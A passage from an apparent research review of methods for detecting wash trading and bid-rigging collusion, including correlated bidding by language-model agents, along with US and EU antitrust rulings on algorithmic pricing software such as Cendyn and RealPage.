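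The figures for token exchanges come from a different kind of evidence. Dubach describes the method as a network classifier, but Sirolly and colleagues describe statistical tests of trade sizes and quote an average above 70%. Their description is more plausible, because centralised exchanges usually don't publish who traded with whom. The tests check, for example, whether the first digits of trade sizes occur as often as expected and whether traders favour round numbers as much as they do on regulated exchanges. They may show that something is wrong with an exchange's volume, but can't identify the accounts responsible.

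Tests without account names are also fragile. One common test, discussed by Fabre and Muni Toke (2025) in *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process*, looks for periods when buying and selling are very unbalanced but the price moves little. The result depends heavily on arbitrary choices, such as whether a period lasts one minute or ten. Fabre and Muni Toke also cite work by Falk and colleagues in which such indirect tests failed substantially. Zwydak, Wątorek and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures* that the number of Bitcoin and Ether trades on the exchange Bitget jumped after mid-May 2025 without a matching rise in volume. They think somebody may have inflated the count, but do not claim to prove wash trading.

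### Market makers, arbitrage and the lack of confirmed cases

A *market maker* offers to buy and sell all day and earns the difference between the two prices. Like a wash trader, it trades constantly, closes its positions and has little interest in the outcome. Arbitrage programs, which exploit price differences between markets, can look even more suspicious. Sirolly and colleagues cite a study of the prediction market Intrade in which two of the largest traders, both engaged in arbitrage, closed more than half of their positions within the same second.

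Network scoring keeps a market maker from being flagged when its customers are ordinary bettors. Suppose the market maker starts with a score of 1 and trades only with people who start at 0 because they hold their shares to the end. If those people trade only with the market maker, its score settles at two-thirds and theirs at one-third, so no threshold in the permitted range would flag the market maker.

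But Polymarket's average score, weighted by volume, was 0.747. A market maker that starts at 1 and trades with accounts averaging that score settles at about 0.87, which is above the lowest permitted threshold. The spillover test should still keep it from being flagged, as long as many of its customers score much lower. In a market where professional programs trade almost only with each other, all the scores could be high and the spillover low, and the method might then flag honest competitors as a wash-trading cluster.

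Profits might help to distinguish wash traders from market makers. Sirolly and colleagues found that the clusters they identified typically lost money overall, since outsiders sometimes intercepted their trades. A market maker that kept losing money would presumably stop. These losses are useful extra evidence, but they can't validate the method on their own, because the researchers measured the profits of clusters that the method had selected.

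Measuring a detection method's false-positive rate or recall requires a set of accounts whose owners are known. Researchers have used partial substitutes. Cao and colleagues inserted artificial wash trades into real order data for seven stocks, which tests whether a method finds the patterns its designers had in mind. Aloosh and Li used leaked records from the defunct exchange Mt. Gox, where trades with the same account on both sides made up 1.4% of bitcoin volume between 2011 and 2013. These are definitely self-trades, but they are also the crudest form of self-dealing.

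The best supporting evidence on Polymarket comes from information that the scores don't use. Two hundred accounts with names beginning "MAY" traded almost exclusively with each other. Their total volume was more than 116 million shares, and their combined loss was $57.86. It's hard to think of an innocent explanation, though this evidence doesn't show who ran the accounts.

Even a strong pattern can leave that question open, as a recent case shows. ReadWrite's *Polymarket Election Markets* summarises a WIRED investigation into a market on Ethiopia's next prime minister. The analysis firm MSR Decode attributed about $284 million of the market's $285 million volume to pairs of accounts that repeatedly traded with each other. They typically held their shares for nine seconds, and over 98% of the round trips left neither side with a gain or loss. Polymarket blocked the accounts, but MSR Decode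 had not established who controlled them or what they intended. Rajiv Sethi, who helped develop the network method, cautioned that apparent wash trading isn't always wash trading.

### What shared funding can show

Investigators often look for common ownership by tracing where accounts got their money. If one account sent money to fifty others, the same person may control all of them. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) uses this method to confirm wash trading in NFTs, digital collectibles whose sales appear on a blockchain. Of the 12,413 cases it reports, 7,839 had a common funder.

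In *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins*, Gafarov (2026) groups accounts by funding links but calls the groups candidates, not verified owners, because a shared service or intermediary can connect unrelated people. For example, thousands of customers may withdraw money from the same exchange, and its account then appears to have funded them all. Leaving out very active accounts reduces this problem, but no one can measure how many errors remain without knowing the true owners.

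The two positions are compatible. *A Game of NFTs* looks at funding only after finding accounts that trade in a circle, and it excludes exchanges and similar services when it traces where the money went. A common funder adds a lot to the trading evidence because it is a different kind of evidence. On its own, it doesn't show that the fifty accounts ever traded with each other. Direct transfers between accounts that also trade together are harder to explain away, and Sirolly and colleagues treat them as strong evidence of common ownership.

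### Self-trades among AI agents

In a marketplace where AI agents sell services to each other and customers choose among them by ratings and completed jobs, an operator with two agents could make one hire the other for work that nobody needs. The operator would keep the payment, and the second agent would gain a completed job and perhaps a good rating. Like a wash trade, this would add to a public record that strangers rely on. If the marketplace takes a 5% fee, faking $1,000 worth of jobs costs $50. Polymarket charged no fees, which made wash trading there much cheaper.

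If the marketplace knows its operators, it could borrow from FINRA's rule and presume that agents supervised by the same people are related. It could let the operator present evidence against this, and leave jobs between related agents out of the public totals. Communication between agents would be a poor sign of a relationship, since unrelated agents also have to communicate to agree on a job. Using the same language model would be a poor sign too, because unrelated operators often do.

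Network scoring would need a different starting score when operators are unknown, because an agent that buys a translation, for example, has no position to close. The score could start as the share of an agent's spending that comes back to it within a week, directly or through other agents. If an agent spends $1,000 and $900 returns, it starts at 0.9. The false positives would be regular business partners. A programming agent and a testing agent may hire each other every day because they work well together, sending a lot of money both ways.

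However, unlike a trade, a job should leave a product behind, so an investigator could check whether anyone used the translation or ran the tested code. A large volume of paid work that nobody used would be much stronger evidence than circular payments alone. The investigator would need access to the work, which a public payment record doesn't provide.

Ratings are harder to judge because agents can give them without any payment. Two agents that praise each other may have the same operator, may favour each other for some other reason, or may simply do good work. An investigator can compare these ratings with the ones outsiders give. If an agent averages 4.9 out of 5 from its regular partners and 3.1 from everyone else, the partners' ratings deserve little weight. This comparison isn't possible for a group of new agents that have worked only for each other, because they have no outside ratings.

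## Tests across bidders: shared models, shared operators and conspiracy

When two accounts bid in the same auctions, an investigator can check whether their bids move together more than shared costs and public information can explain, even if the accounts never trade with each other and so leave no payments to trace.

### Bids that should be independent

In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) showed that when competing firms privately estimate their own costs, their bids should be statistically independent once an analyst accounts for everything the firms publicly know about each other's costs. To test this, the analyst predicts each bid from the public information and keeps the residual. Knowing that one firm bid 4% above its prediction should not help the analyst guess whether its rival did too.

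They applied this to contracts for seal coating, a cheap treatment for road surfaces, in Minnesota and the Dakotas. The predictions used an engineer's cost estimate, each firm's distance from the site and its backlog of work, among other things. Four of the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions failed the test at the 5% level, whereas chance would produce about one. Only one of the four pairs had met often, in 67 auctions. Its residual correlation was −0.52, so one firm tended to bid higher than predicted when the other bid lower. Cover bids could cause this, and the owner of one of the two firms had received a prison sentence for bid-rigging in the 1980s. But Bajari and Ye concluded that competition was the better explanation, because collusion would have required profit margins that two veterans of the industry found implausible.

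A shared cost that the analyst can't see also breaks independence. Suppose two of three bidders always use the same subcontractor. When the subcontractor's quote is high, both bid high, and their residuals rise together although they haven't colluded. Bajari and Ye ran into a similar problem when many pairs failed the first version of their test. They described the pattern to contractors, who pointed out that firms bid differently in states whose regulations they know well. The final test took this into account.

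The test can also miss a cartel. As with the variance screen, firms can pass by all adding the same percentage to their competitive bids. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had deliberately passed their tests, but Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, describe one that came close. From 1999 to 2005, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino met every week to share out contracts. They calculated their bids before the meeting and favoured firms that were near the site and had little other work, much as competition would have. All the firms were colluding, and the cartel raised prices by an estimated 45% or more, but only 17 of 103 pairs of firms failed the independence test. After the cartel collapsed, 4 of 47 pairs failed. On these figures, a failure only about doubles the odds of collusion.

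A companion test checks whether a firm responds to all its rivals in the same way, given their costs. It did worse, flagging 33% of pairs during the cartel and 54% afterwards, though the later figure covers only 26 pairs. In *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015), by contrast, all but one of the tested pairs of frequent bidders failed the independence test. Because the independence test can pass most of a proven cartel and fail almost every tested pair in another market, an investigator can't interpret a failure without knowing how much dependence is normal in the market concerned.

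### Coordination that leaves each bidder's record unchanged

The Ticino firms charged too much but mostly passed a test that compares bidders. Xu and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which coordination can be detected only by comparing bidders.

In the simplest case, two bidders compete to buy something, and each one's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller receives the higher bid. If the bids are independent, the higher one averages 2/3. If they are always identical, it averages 1/2, so the seller receives a quarter less, even though each bidder's bids follow the same distribution in both cases. Dependence can also benefit the seller. If one bidder bids above 1/2 exactly when the other bids below 1/2, the higher bid averages 3/4.

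Suppose an auditor examines one bidder's history with a test that flags 5% of honest bidders. A coordinated bidder produces any given history with the same probability as an honest one, so the test also flags 5% of coordinated bidders, however long the history is. The proof assumes that whatever links the bids changes independently from round to round. An influence that persists would leave a pattern in each bidder's own history that a test could detect.

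Comparing two bidders avoids the problem. On a chart with one bidder's bids along each axis, independent bids fill the square and identical bids lie on the diagonal. In simulations with two coordinated bidders among eight, the pairwise test eventually detected the coordination every time. A set of single-bidder tests flagged 2% of cases after 20,000 rounds, no more than its permitted false-alarm rate.

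Xu and colleagues say that every empirical method they know of for detecting algorithmic collusion uses one agent's prices. This fits most research on pricing programs, but in cartel screening, the variance and missing-bids screens already compare rivals' bids.

Coordination that hurts the seller doesn't always help the bidders either, because two bidders who go low together may lose to an outsider. In the simulations, the coordinated bidders gained whenever the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably. When the only outsider always bid 0.9, both the coordinated bidders and the seller were worse off.

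The proof doesn't cover regret audits, which also use the results of each bid, and those results depend on rivals. A coordinated bidder has some calibrated regret, because it could earn more by using what it can infer about the other's bid. But honest bidders whose bids vary for no good reason also have regret, and in the simulations they had more. In one setting the honest bidders' regret averaged 0.0084, and strong coordination lowered it by 0.0060, so any audit that passed the honest bidders would also have passed the coordinated ones.

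Xu and colleagues have not proved this in general, and it depends on the variation in honest bidders' bids being a mistake. If their bids vary because they use private information well, their regret should be close to zero, and a stricter audit might separate the two groups.

### Bidders built on the same language model

Two firms could fall into this pattern without knowing it by building their bidding agents on the same language model. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, which made 60 agents. The agents bid on the same artificial orders without communicating, for 200 rounds at each of five *sampling temperatures*, which control how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

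Each order had six features, such as its size and urgency. The researchers compared several auditors, because how much of the agents' bidding remains unexplained depends on what the auditor takes into account. The weakest auditor predicted bids from two features, while the strictest used all six, allowed for interactions between them, and made its predictions for rounds it hadn't used to fit the model.

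| Sampling temperature | Same model, weakest auditor | Same model, strictest auditor (95% interval) | Different models, strictest auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.070 (−0.025 to 0.154) | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.053 (0.030 to 0.078) | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.009 (−0.025 to 0.031) | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | −0.008 (−0.032 to 0.014) | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | −0.004 (−0.024 to 0.015) | −0.001 |

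The main contrast, 0.053 against 0.0001, comes from the strictest auditor at a temperature of 0.3. With the weakest auditor, the first figure would have been 0.110, but about half of that came only from the agents responding alike to features this auditor did not account for.

The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests, because under the strictest auditor the interval excludes zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. The decline with temperature is better supported, since it appears under every auditor and is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.002 under the strictest). Average correlations also varied widely between developers, from 0.17 to −0.05.

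The effect is also too small to identify a particular pair. Over 200 rounds, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.07 in either direction. An investigator would need roughly 2,800 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.053.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature. This would probably weaken the dependence, but it could cost the agents' owners money, because bids became much more scattered as the temperature rose. Many of the models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by 2026 standards, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

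Prompts can affect the correlation between bids far more than shared models do. *Beyond Independent Values* (2026) simulates auctions for advertising in chatbot conversations, with language models bidding on behalf of competing brands. The agents for two brands saw the same demand signal, and their bids had a correlation of 0.78 when they were prompted to judge the conversation and 0.06 when they were prompted to calculate. An auditor who couldn't see the demand signal might mistake the higher correlation for evidence of conspiracy.

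### Why forecasts look more alike than bids

Different models do make similar mistakes on other tasks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the standard formula for averaging forecasts, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones, though Spiro puts the number at about 1.3.

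Part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measures errors. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, which suggests that the models really are unusually alike. But the 0.77 figure isn't comparable with a residual correlation between bids.

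Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this flaw by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one set of questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

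Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast with bidding to forecasts having a right answer, which all competent models approach, while bids leave room for individual strategy. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving the same models both tasks. If it is right, the outputs of agents that check code or facts will be more correlated than those of agents that bid, even when operators choose different models.

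### Ethereum bidders that already look alike

Xu and colleagues studied Ethereum to find out how much dependence is normal in a real market. The blockchain adds about 7,200 blocks of transactions a day, and whoever is due to propose the next block can auction the job of assembling it. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2024) reports that these auctions produce about 90% of blocks. The bidders, called *builders*, attach a cryptographic identity to each bid, and intermediaries publish the amounts, so researchers can follow an identity through thousands of auctions without knowing who owns it.

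Builders can bid alike for legitimate reasons. *Boost+* (2026) explains that they draw on the same pool of public transactions, and that traders may send the same package of transactions to several builders to improve its chances of inclusion. A valuable package can raise several bids at once, as a shared subcontractor's quote does in road building.

The data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 bidders. Public information left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained. Among pairs that had met in at least 1,000 auctions, one in twenty had a residual correlation above 0.909. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection, one in twenty had a correlation above 0.050. A screen that flags no more than 5% of these pairs in the original data would need a cutoff of about 0.9.

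Collecting more data barely changes this. When the number of auctions for the same 55 pairs rose from 100 to 3,000, the level of correlation that chance could explain fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the level that one pair in twenty exceeded fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. The high correlations remain because they are real, and more auctions only make the estimates of them more precise.

Some of those pairs have the same operator. Removing those identifiable from ownership labels lowered the threshold to 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time lowered it to 0.50, still about 20 times what sampling error alone would require. The last step assumes that such pairs share infrastructure, so 0.50 is too low if some are genuine competitors.

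The paper's threshold could also be too high. Xu and colleagues treat the remaining pairs as honest, but nobody has checked that they are. If some were conspiring, the true threshold would be lower and detection would be easier than the paper suggests.

The researchers estimate that five builders coordinating their bids could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue at a correlation of 0.50, and 10.6% at about 0.9. They calculated these figures by rearranging bids, so the figures are not evidence that any builders coordinated.

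A screen for conspiracy would first have flagged five pairs of identities in the data that had correlations of up to 0.992 and hardly ever outbid each other. But each pair belonged to a single operator, which is lawful and common in this market.

### Counting independent decision-makers

Since a conspiracy and a shared operator can leave the same trace, Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of telling the two apart. They measure this with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of squared market shares. Four equal bidders give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If two of them have the same operator, the index rises to 0.375.

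On one day of Ethereum data, using each bidder's share of leading bids, the index changed as follows.

| How the researchers grouped bidders | Groups | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| By labelled operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| By labelled operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Grouping bidders by label alone raised measured concentration by 247.5%, and also grouping those that bid similarly brought the rise to 324.5%. A market that appears to have dozens of bidders may therefore be closer to one with four.

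Residual correlation identifies pairs of identities that share an operator well, with an AUROC of 0.951. At a cut-off of 0.80, it found 23 of the 24 known pairs and flagged 5.4% of the other pairs, some of which may also share an operator. But the 24 pairs come from only six operators, so a few unusual operators could change the result. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.754 to 0.993.

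The labels are also incomplete, covering 24 of 48 builders, because researchers can label a builder only through blocks it has won. A longer sample doesn't solve this, because the 24-day data contained few winning blocks and had labels for only 9 of 39 builders.

Bidding data can supplement ownership records but are a poor replacement for them, because grouping bidders by similar bids is unreliable without labels. At a cut-off of 0.90, this method split one operator's five identities across groups and merged two separately labelled operators that together made 17.5% of the leading bids. The estimated rise in concentration ranged from 63% to 189% depending only on the order in which the program handled ties.

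Xu and colleagues acknowledge that block builders don't run language models. Their July 2026 preprint connects the agent experiment to the Ethereum data by argument, without measuring how alike independent language-model bidders are in a real market. Counting every agent built on one model as a single decision-maker would also be a mistake, because by the formula for averaging forecasts, two bidders with a correlation of 0.053 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

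### The case for pairwise screens

Pairwise tests are unusually hard to apply to Ethereum because its bidders share so much of what they sell. In the seal-coating data, 19 of 23 pairs passed the independence test once the analysts understood the industry's costs. An authority should measure the normal level of dependence in each market before choosing a threshold. Where that level is low, a correlation of 0.5 could be very informative.

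Other pairwise methods have worked well on proven cartels. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021) plots one firm's bids against those of its competitors and trains an image-recognition program to distinguish collusion from competition in the plots. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this approach averaged 95% accuracy on new cases from the same country when the cartel included every bidder. It also reports that bid-rigging changed the pattern of bids in a similar way in 12 of 13 markets, although the normal level differed between markets, even within a country.

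Pairwise tests can also detect coordination that price tests miss, and vice versa. A cartel that adds the same percentage to every bid can pass a pairwise test of independence, but a comparison with competitive prices could expose it. Coordination that leaves each bidder's own distribution of bids unchanged passes the price comparison, but it fails the pairwise test if the bids are more dependent on each other than is normal for the market.

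A false alarm can be resolved with little effort if the first response to a flag is a request for ownership records. If a screen had flagged the Ethereum pair at 0.992, its operator could have resolved the matter by showing that it ran both identities. If the operators are different and both use AI agents, an investigator with access could replace one agent's model and rerun both agents on the same inputs. If the correlation disappears, the shared model is the likely cause. If it persists, the investigator could next compare the agents' prompts and data sources.

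## Courts and regulators: what counts as proof without an agreement

If ownership records show that two bidders with suspiciously similar bids are separate firms, an authority still has to decide whether they broke the law. In the United States, that usually depends on whether they agreed to act together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts read all three words as requiring some form of agreement. Rivals who only watch one another and keep their prices high don't violate Section 1, even if customers pay as much as they would pay a cartel.

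### Why high prices alone are lawful

Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, traces this rule to problems of proof and remedy. Proof is hard because parallel prices can arise with or without an agreement. If four landlords all raise their rents by 8% after a large employer moves to town, they may have agreed, or each may have noticed that more people want flats.

Even a court that could rule out the innocent explanation would struggle to write an order. Telling a shop to ignore its rivals' prices would stop it from undercutting them. Telling it to charge the competitive price would turn the judge into a price regulator, who would have to update the order as demand changed. In the earlier market with two sellers, a rise in demand from 12 to 15 would raise the competitive price from 4 to 5. Hiding prices from rivals would also hide them from customers.

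Lawyers debated whether antitrust law should reach rivals who coordinate prices without an explicit agreement long before pricing software existed. In the 1960s Donald Turner, who went on to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that no workable court order could stop rivals from taking each other into account. Richard Posner, later a judge, replied that a firm that raises its price in the hope that others will follow is making an offer, which the others accept by following. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

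When competitors agree on prices, the law treats the agreement the same way whether or not software carries it out. In 2015 an online poster seller, David Topkins, pleaded guilty in the United States to writing code that carried out a price agreement with his competitors. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined a seller in a related case the following year.

### Plus factors

Claimants rarely have direct evidence of an agreement, so courts let them prove one from circumstances. Parallel conduct alone isn't enough; they must show additional evidence, called *plus factors*. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave a non-exhaustive list of three kinds in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026): a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

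Statistics can provide some of the evidence that courts and regulators consider. A price chart can show parallel conduct, and a structural break can show that firms suddenly abandoned an old practice. A regret audit or a missing-bids test can show that a firm passed up profit, apparently against its own interest.

But courts discount this kind of evidence in a market with few sellers. If a seller expects its rival to match any price cut, keeping its price high is in its own interest even without an agreement. The Third Circuit acknowledges that evidence of motive and apparent self-sacrifice may show only that a few firms depend on one another. A failed regret audit would therefore be weak evidence of an agreement in markets with few sellers, which are also where simulated programs most easily reach high prices.

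How much the evidence must prove also depends on the stage of the case. A complaint only has to make an agreement plausible. If it does, the claimant can demand the other side's documents and data, which may include the pricing logs that an audit needs. Later, to get to trial on circumstantial evidence, the claimant generally has to produce evidence that tends to exclude independent action, so a price chart that was enough for the complaint may not be enough to reach trial.

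### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law also prohibits *concerted practices*, in which firms do not reach an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The EU's Court of Justice gave this definition in a 1972 case about dyestuffs. Firms may still adapt to what their rivals do. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible, so purely tacit collusion escapes this prohibition in Europe too.

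Even slight contact can allow a court to presume coordination. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap their online discounts at 3%, then changed the software to do so. The agencies didn't have to reply. The EU Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that an agency which knew of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless the agency had distanced itself, for example by publicly objecting or by systematically giving larger discounts. Proof that the operator had sent the message was not enough on its own to show that an agency had read it.

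The European Commission's guidelines, revised in 2023, treat a pricing algorithm as under its user's control, so a firm can't escape liability by blaming the program. This establishes who is responsible for a concerted practice, but a high price that a program learns to set isn't necessarily the result of one.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used Cendyn's pricing software, and guests in both cities sued. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The court wrote that competing hotels would certainly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's prices, but these hotels had each bought a licence separately. The guests had also alleged an agreement among the hotels, but they dropped this claim on appeal, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.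 In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn's software its private prices and occupancy figures, that the software combined them to recommend prices to every hotel, and that all the hotels knew this. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. They needed special permission to override one, and Cendyn scored them on how often they did. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

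The hotels' knowledge of the shared data and their near-total compliance with the software's recommendations served as evidence of an agreement in place of a promise between them. The compliance seems to be the weaker evidence, because a hotel that bought good software for its own reasons would also accept most of its recommendations. A 90% acceptance rate therefore hardly changes the odds that there was an agreement. Compliance is stronger evidence if, as the guests claim, the hotels followed the software when a lower price would have earned them more.

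The guests offered public statistics as evidence. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casino-hotels have an unusual reason to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble, but the judges overstated the case when they wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion. American consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for over half of the 25% increase. Learning programs can also keep prices high without sharing any private data, at least in simulations. Occupancy mostly rose at one of the defendants, Hard Rock, which opened only in 2018.

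The hotels adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018. The trial judge counted this against the guests, but the Third Circuit thought it might be irrelevant, because the guests alleged a conspiracy in the later use of the software, not in its purchase. The staggered dates might even be useful to an economist, because Harrington's test for coordinated adoption requires them.

Lawyers differ on how much the Third and Ninth Circuits disagree. Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette* describes an arguable split, but also reports a footnote in which the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if the software shared hotels' confidential data. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the difference to the facts alleged. The second explanation fits better, particularly because the Ninth Circuit never had to rule on an agreement among the hotels. The Third Circuit made no finding about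 how the software works, and the guests still have to prove their claims.

### RealPage

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement, one to share sensitive data and the other to use software that aligned competing landlords' prices. Each landlord had signed only with RealPage. As evidence that the landlords understood the effect, the government cited remarks by RealPage and landlords that a rising tide lifts all ships. It also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategy at RealPage's user meetings.

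One disputed feature was a pair of limits calculated from competitors' data. According to the complaint, the software never recommended a rent below the lower limit but could recommend one above the upper limit. Suppose the limits are $1,900 and $2,100, and the software's model calculates $1,800 in half of the cases and $2,200 in the other half. The software then recommends $1,900 and $2,200, an average of $2,050. If it enforced both limits, or neither, the average would be $2,000. A design like this raises rents even if the landlords never consider one another.

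The settlement, which Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports a judge approved in May, regulates what goes into the software and how it behaves:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may generally use only the landlord's own private data and public data.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state.
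- If rents may exceed the upper limit by some percentage, they must be able to fall below the lower limit by the same percentage, and the landlord chooses it.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make them hard to reject.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the code. The order runs for seven years, though the government can end it after four. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

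These terms partly answer Turner's objection, because nobody has to work out the right rent. But they leave a large gap, because two landlords whose separate programs learn from each other's advertised rents would comply with every term. The programs in the Q-learning experiments needed nothing more than that to coordinate.

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for one landlord, Willow Bridge, goes a little further and would bar the company from agreeing "expressly or tacitly" with other owners or managers to use a particular pricing product. The ban would cover the choice of software but not the prices that separate programs reach.

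In October 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss the states' case against RealPage (Perlman 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). A New Jersey case is also going ahead because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). The renters' lawsuits have produced the largest sums. On 15 October a judge gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, who deny breaking the law (Realtid, *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*). The settlements don't include RealPage. Settlements this large show that the landlords took the risk of losing seriously, but they don't establish that anyone conspired.

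### Laws that change the test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. It has used this power against Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm, and a court let the claim proceed in 2024. But Sethi reports that because the court treated Nessie as one firm's conduct, the FTC also had to show anticompetitive intent.

States have addressed pricing algorithms more directly. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* lists laws passed in California, New York and Connecticut. California's AB 325, signed in October 2025, defines a *common pricing algorithm* as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the prices that such an algorithm recommends, and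 a coercion claim doesn't require proof that competitors agreed. Courts will have to decide how much pressure counts as coercion, including whether features like Cendyn's override permissions and scores would qualify.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start any case under California's main antitrust law. The claimant must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This change applies only to the complaint, so a claimant must still prove the conspiracy to win a conspiracy claim.

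New York's law, also from October 2025, covers only rented homes but changes more. It applies to software that collects data on rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, processes the data with an algorithm and recommends rents or other terms. The data don't have to be confidential. A landlord breaks the law by setting rents on such recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard. A claimant therefore has to show what the software does and what the landlord knew or recklessly ignored about it, but doesn't have to show that the landlord had any understanding with its competitors.

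Both laws depend on competitors using the same tool. If two landlords each train their own program and the programs learn to keep rents high, neither law helps the tenants much.

### Electricity markets that act on the price

American electricity markets have a rule that requires no proof of agreement or intent. Power stations submit offers to an operator, which runs an auction to decide who generates and at what price. A station that a city can't do without could demand almost any price. Many operators therefore apply a *conduct test* to the offer and an *impact test* to its effect on the market price. If an offer fails both, the operator replaces it with the station's *reference level*, an estimate of what the station would have offered under competition. The estimate usually comes from the station's accepted offers in recent competitive periods, adjusted for fuel prices, or from its costs.

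New York's operator, NYISO, sets out its thresholds in Attachment H of its services tariff. In most of the state, an energy offer fails the conduct test if it exceeds the reference level by more than 300% or $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower. It fails the impact test if it raises the market price by more than 200% or $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower. The operator can measure the impact by rerunning the auction with the reference level in place of the offer. The table applies these rules to a station with a reference level of $40.

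| Offer | Market price with this offer | Market price with the reference level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $130 | $45 | Offer stands, because it is only $90 above the reference level |
| $150 | $60 | $45 | Offer stands, because other stations keep the price down |
| $150 | $150 | $45 | Operator replaces the offer with $40 |

Stricter limits apply in areas such as New York City when power lines into them are full. The conduct threshold is then

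threshold = 0.02 × average price × 8,760 / hours in the year when the lines are full

If the average price is $50 and an area depends on its local stations for 1,000 hours, a station there may offer at most $8.76 above its reference level. This margin shrinks as the number of those hours rises.

The rule can catch a program that has learned to overcharge as easily as a person who meant to. EU market-abuse law and FINRA's self-trade rule also don't require proof of a bad purpose, but neither resets a price. The rule's weakness is the size of the margins it allows. In the first row, customers pay nearly three times the competitive price and the offer stands. Several stations could coordinate at that level and all pass the test.

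The rule is also hard to copy in other markets. An electricity market operator knows a good deal about each station's fuel costs and can rerun the market in minutes. No authority can rerun the market for hotel rooms, and most sellers' costs are far harder to determine. The rule also amounts to price regulation, which antitrust judges have always refused to take on.

### Whether learned collusion should be illegal

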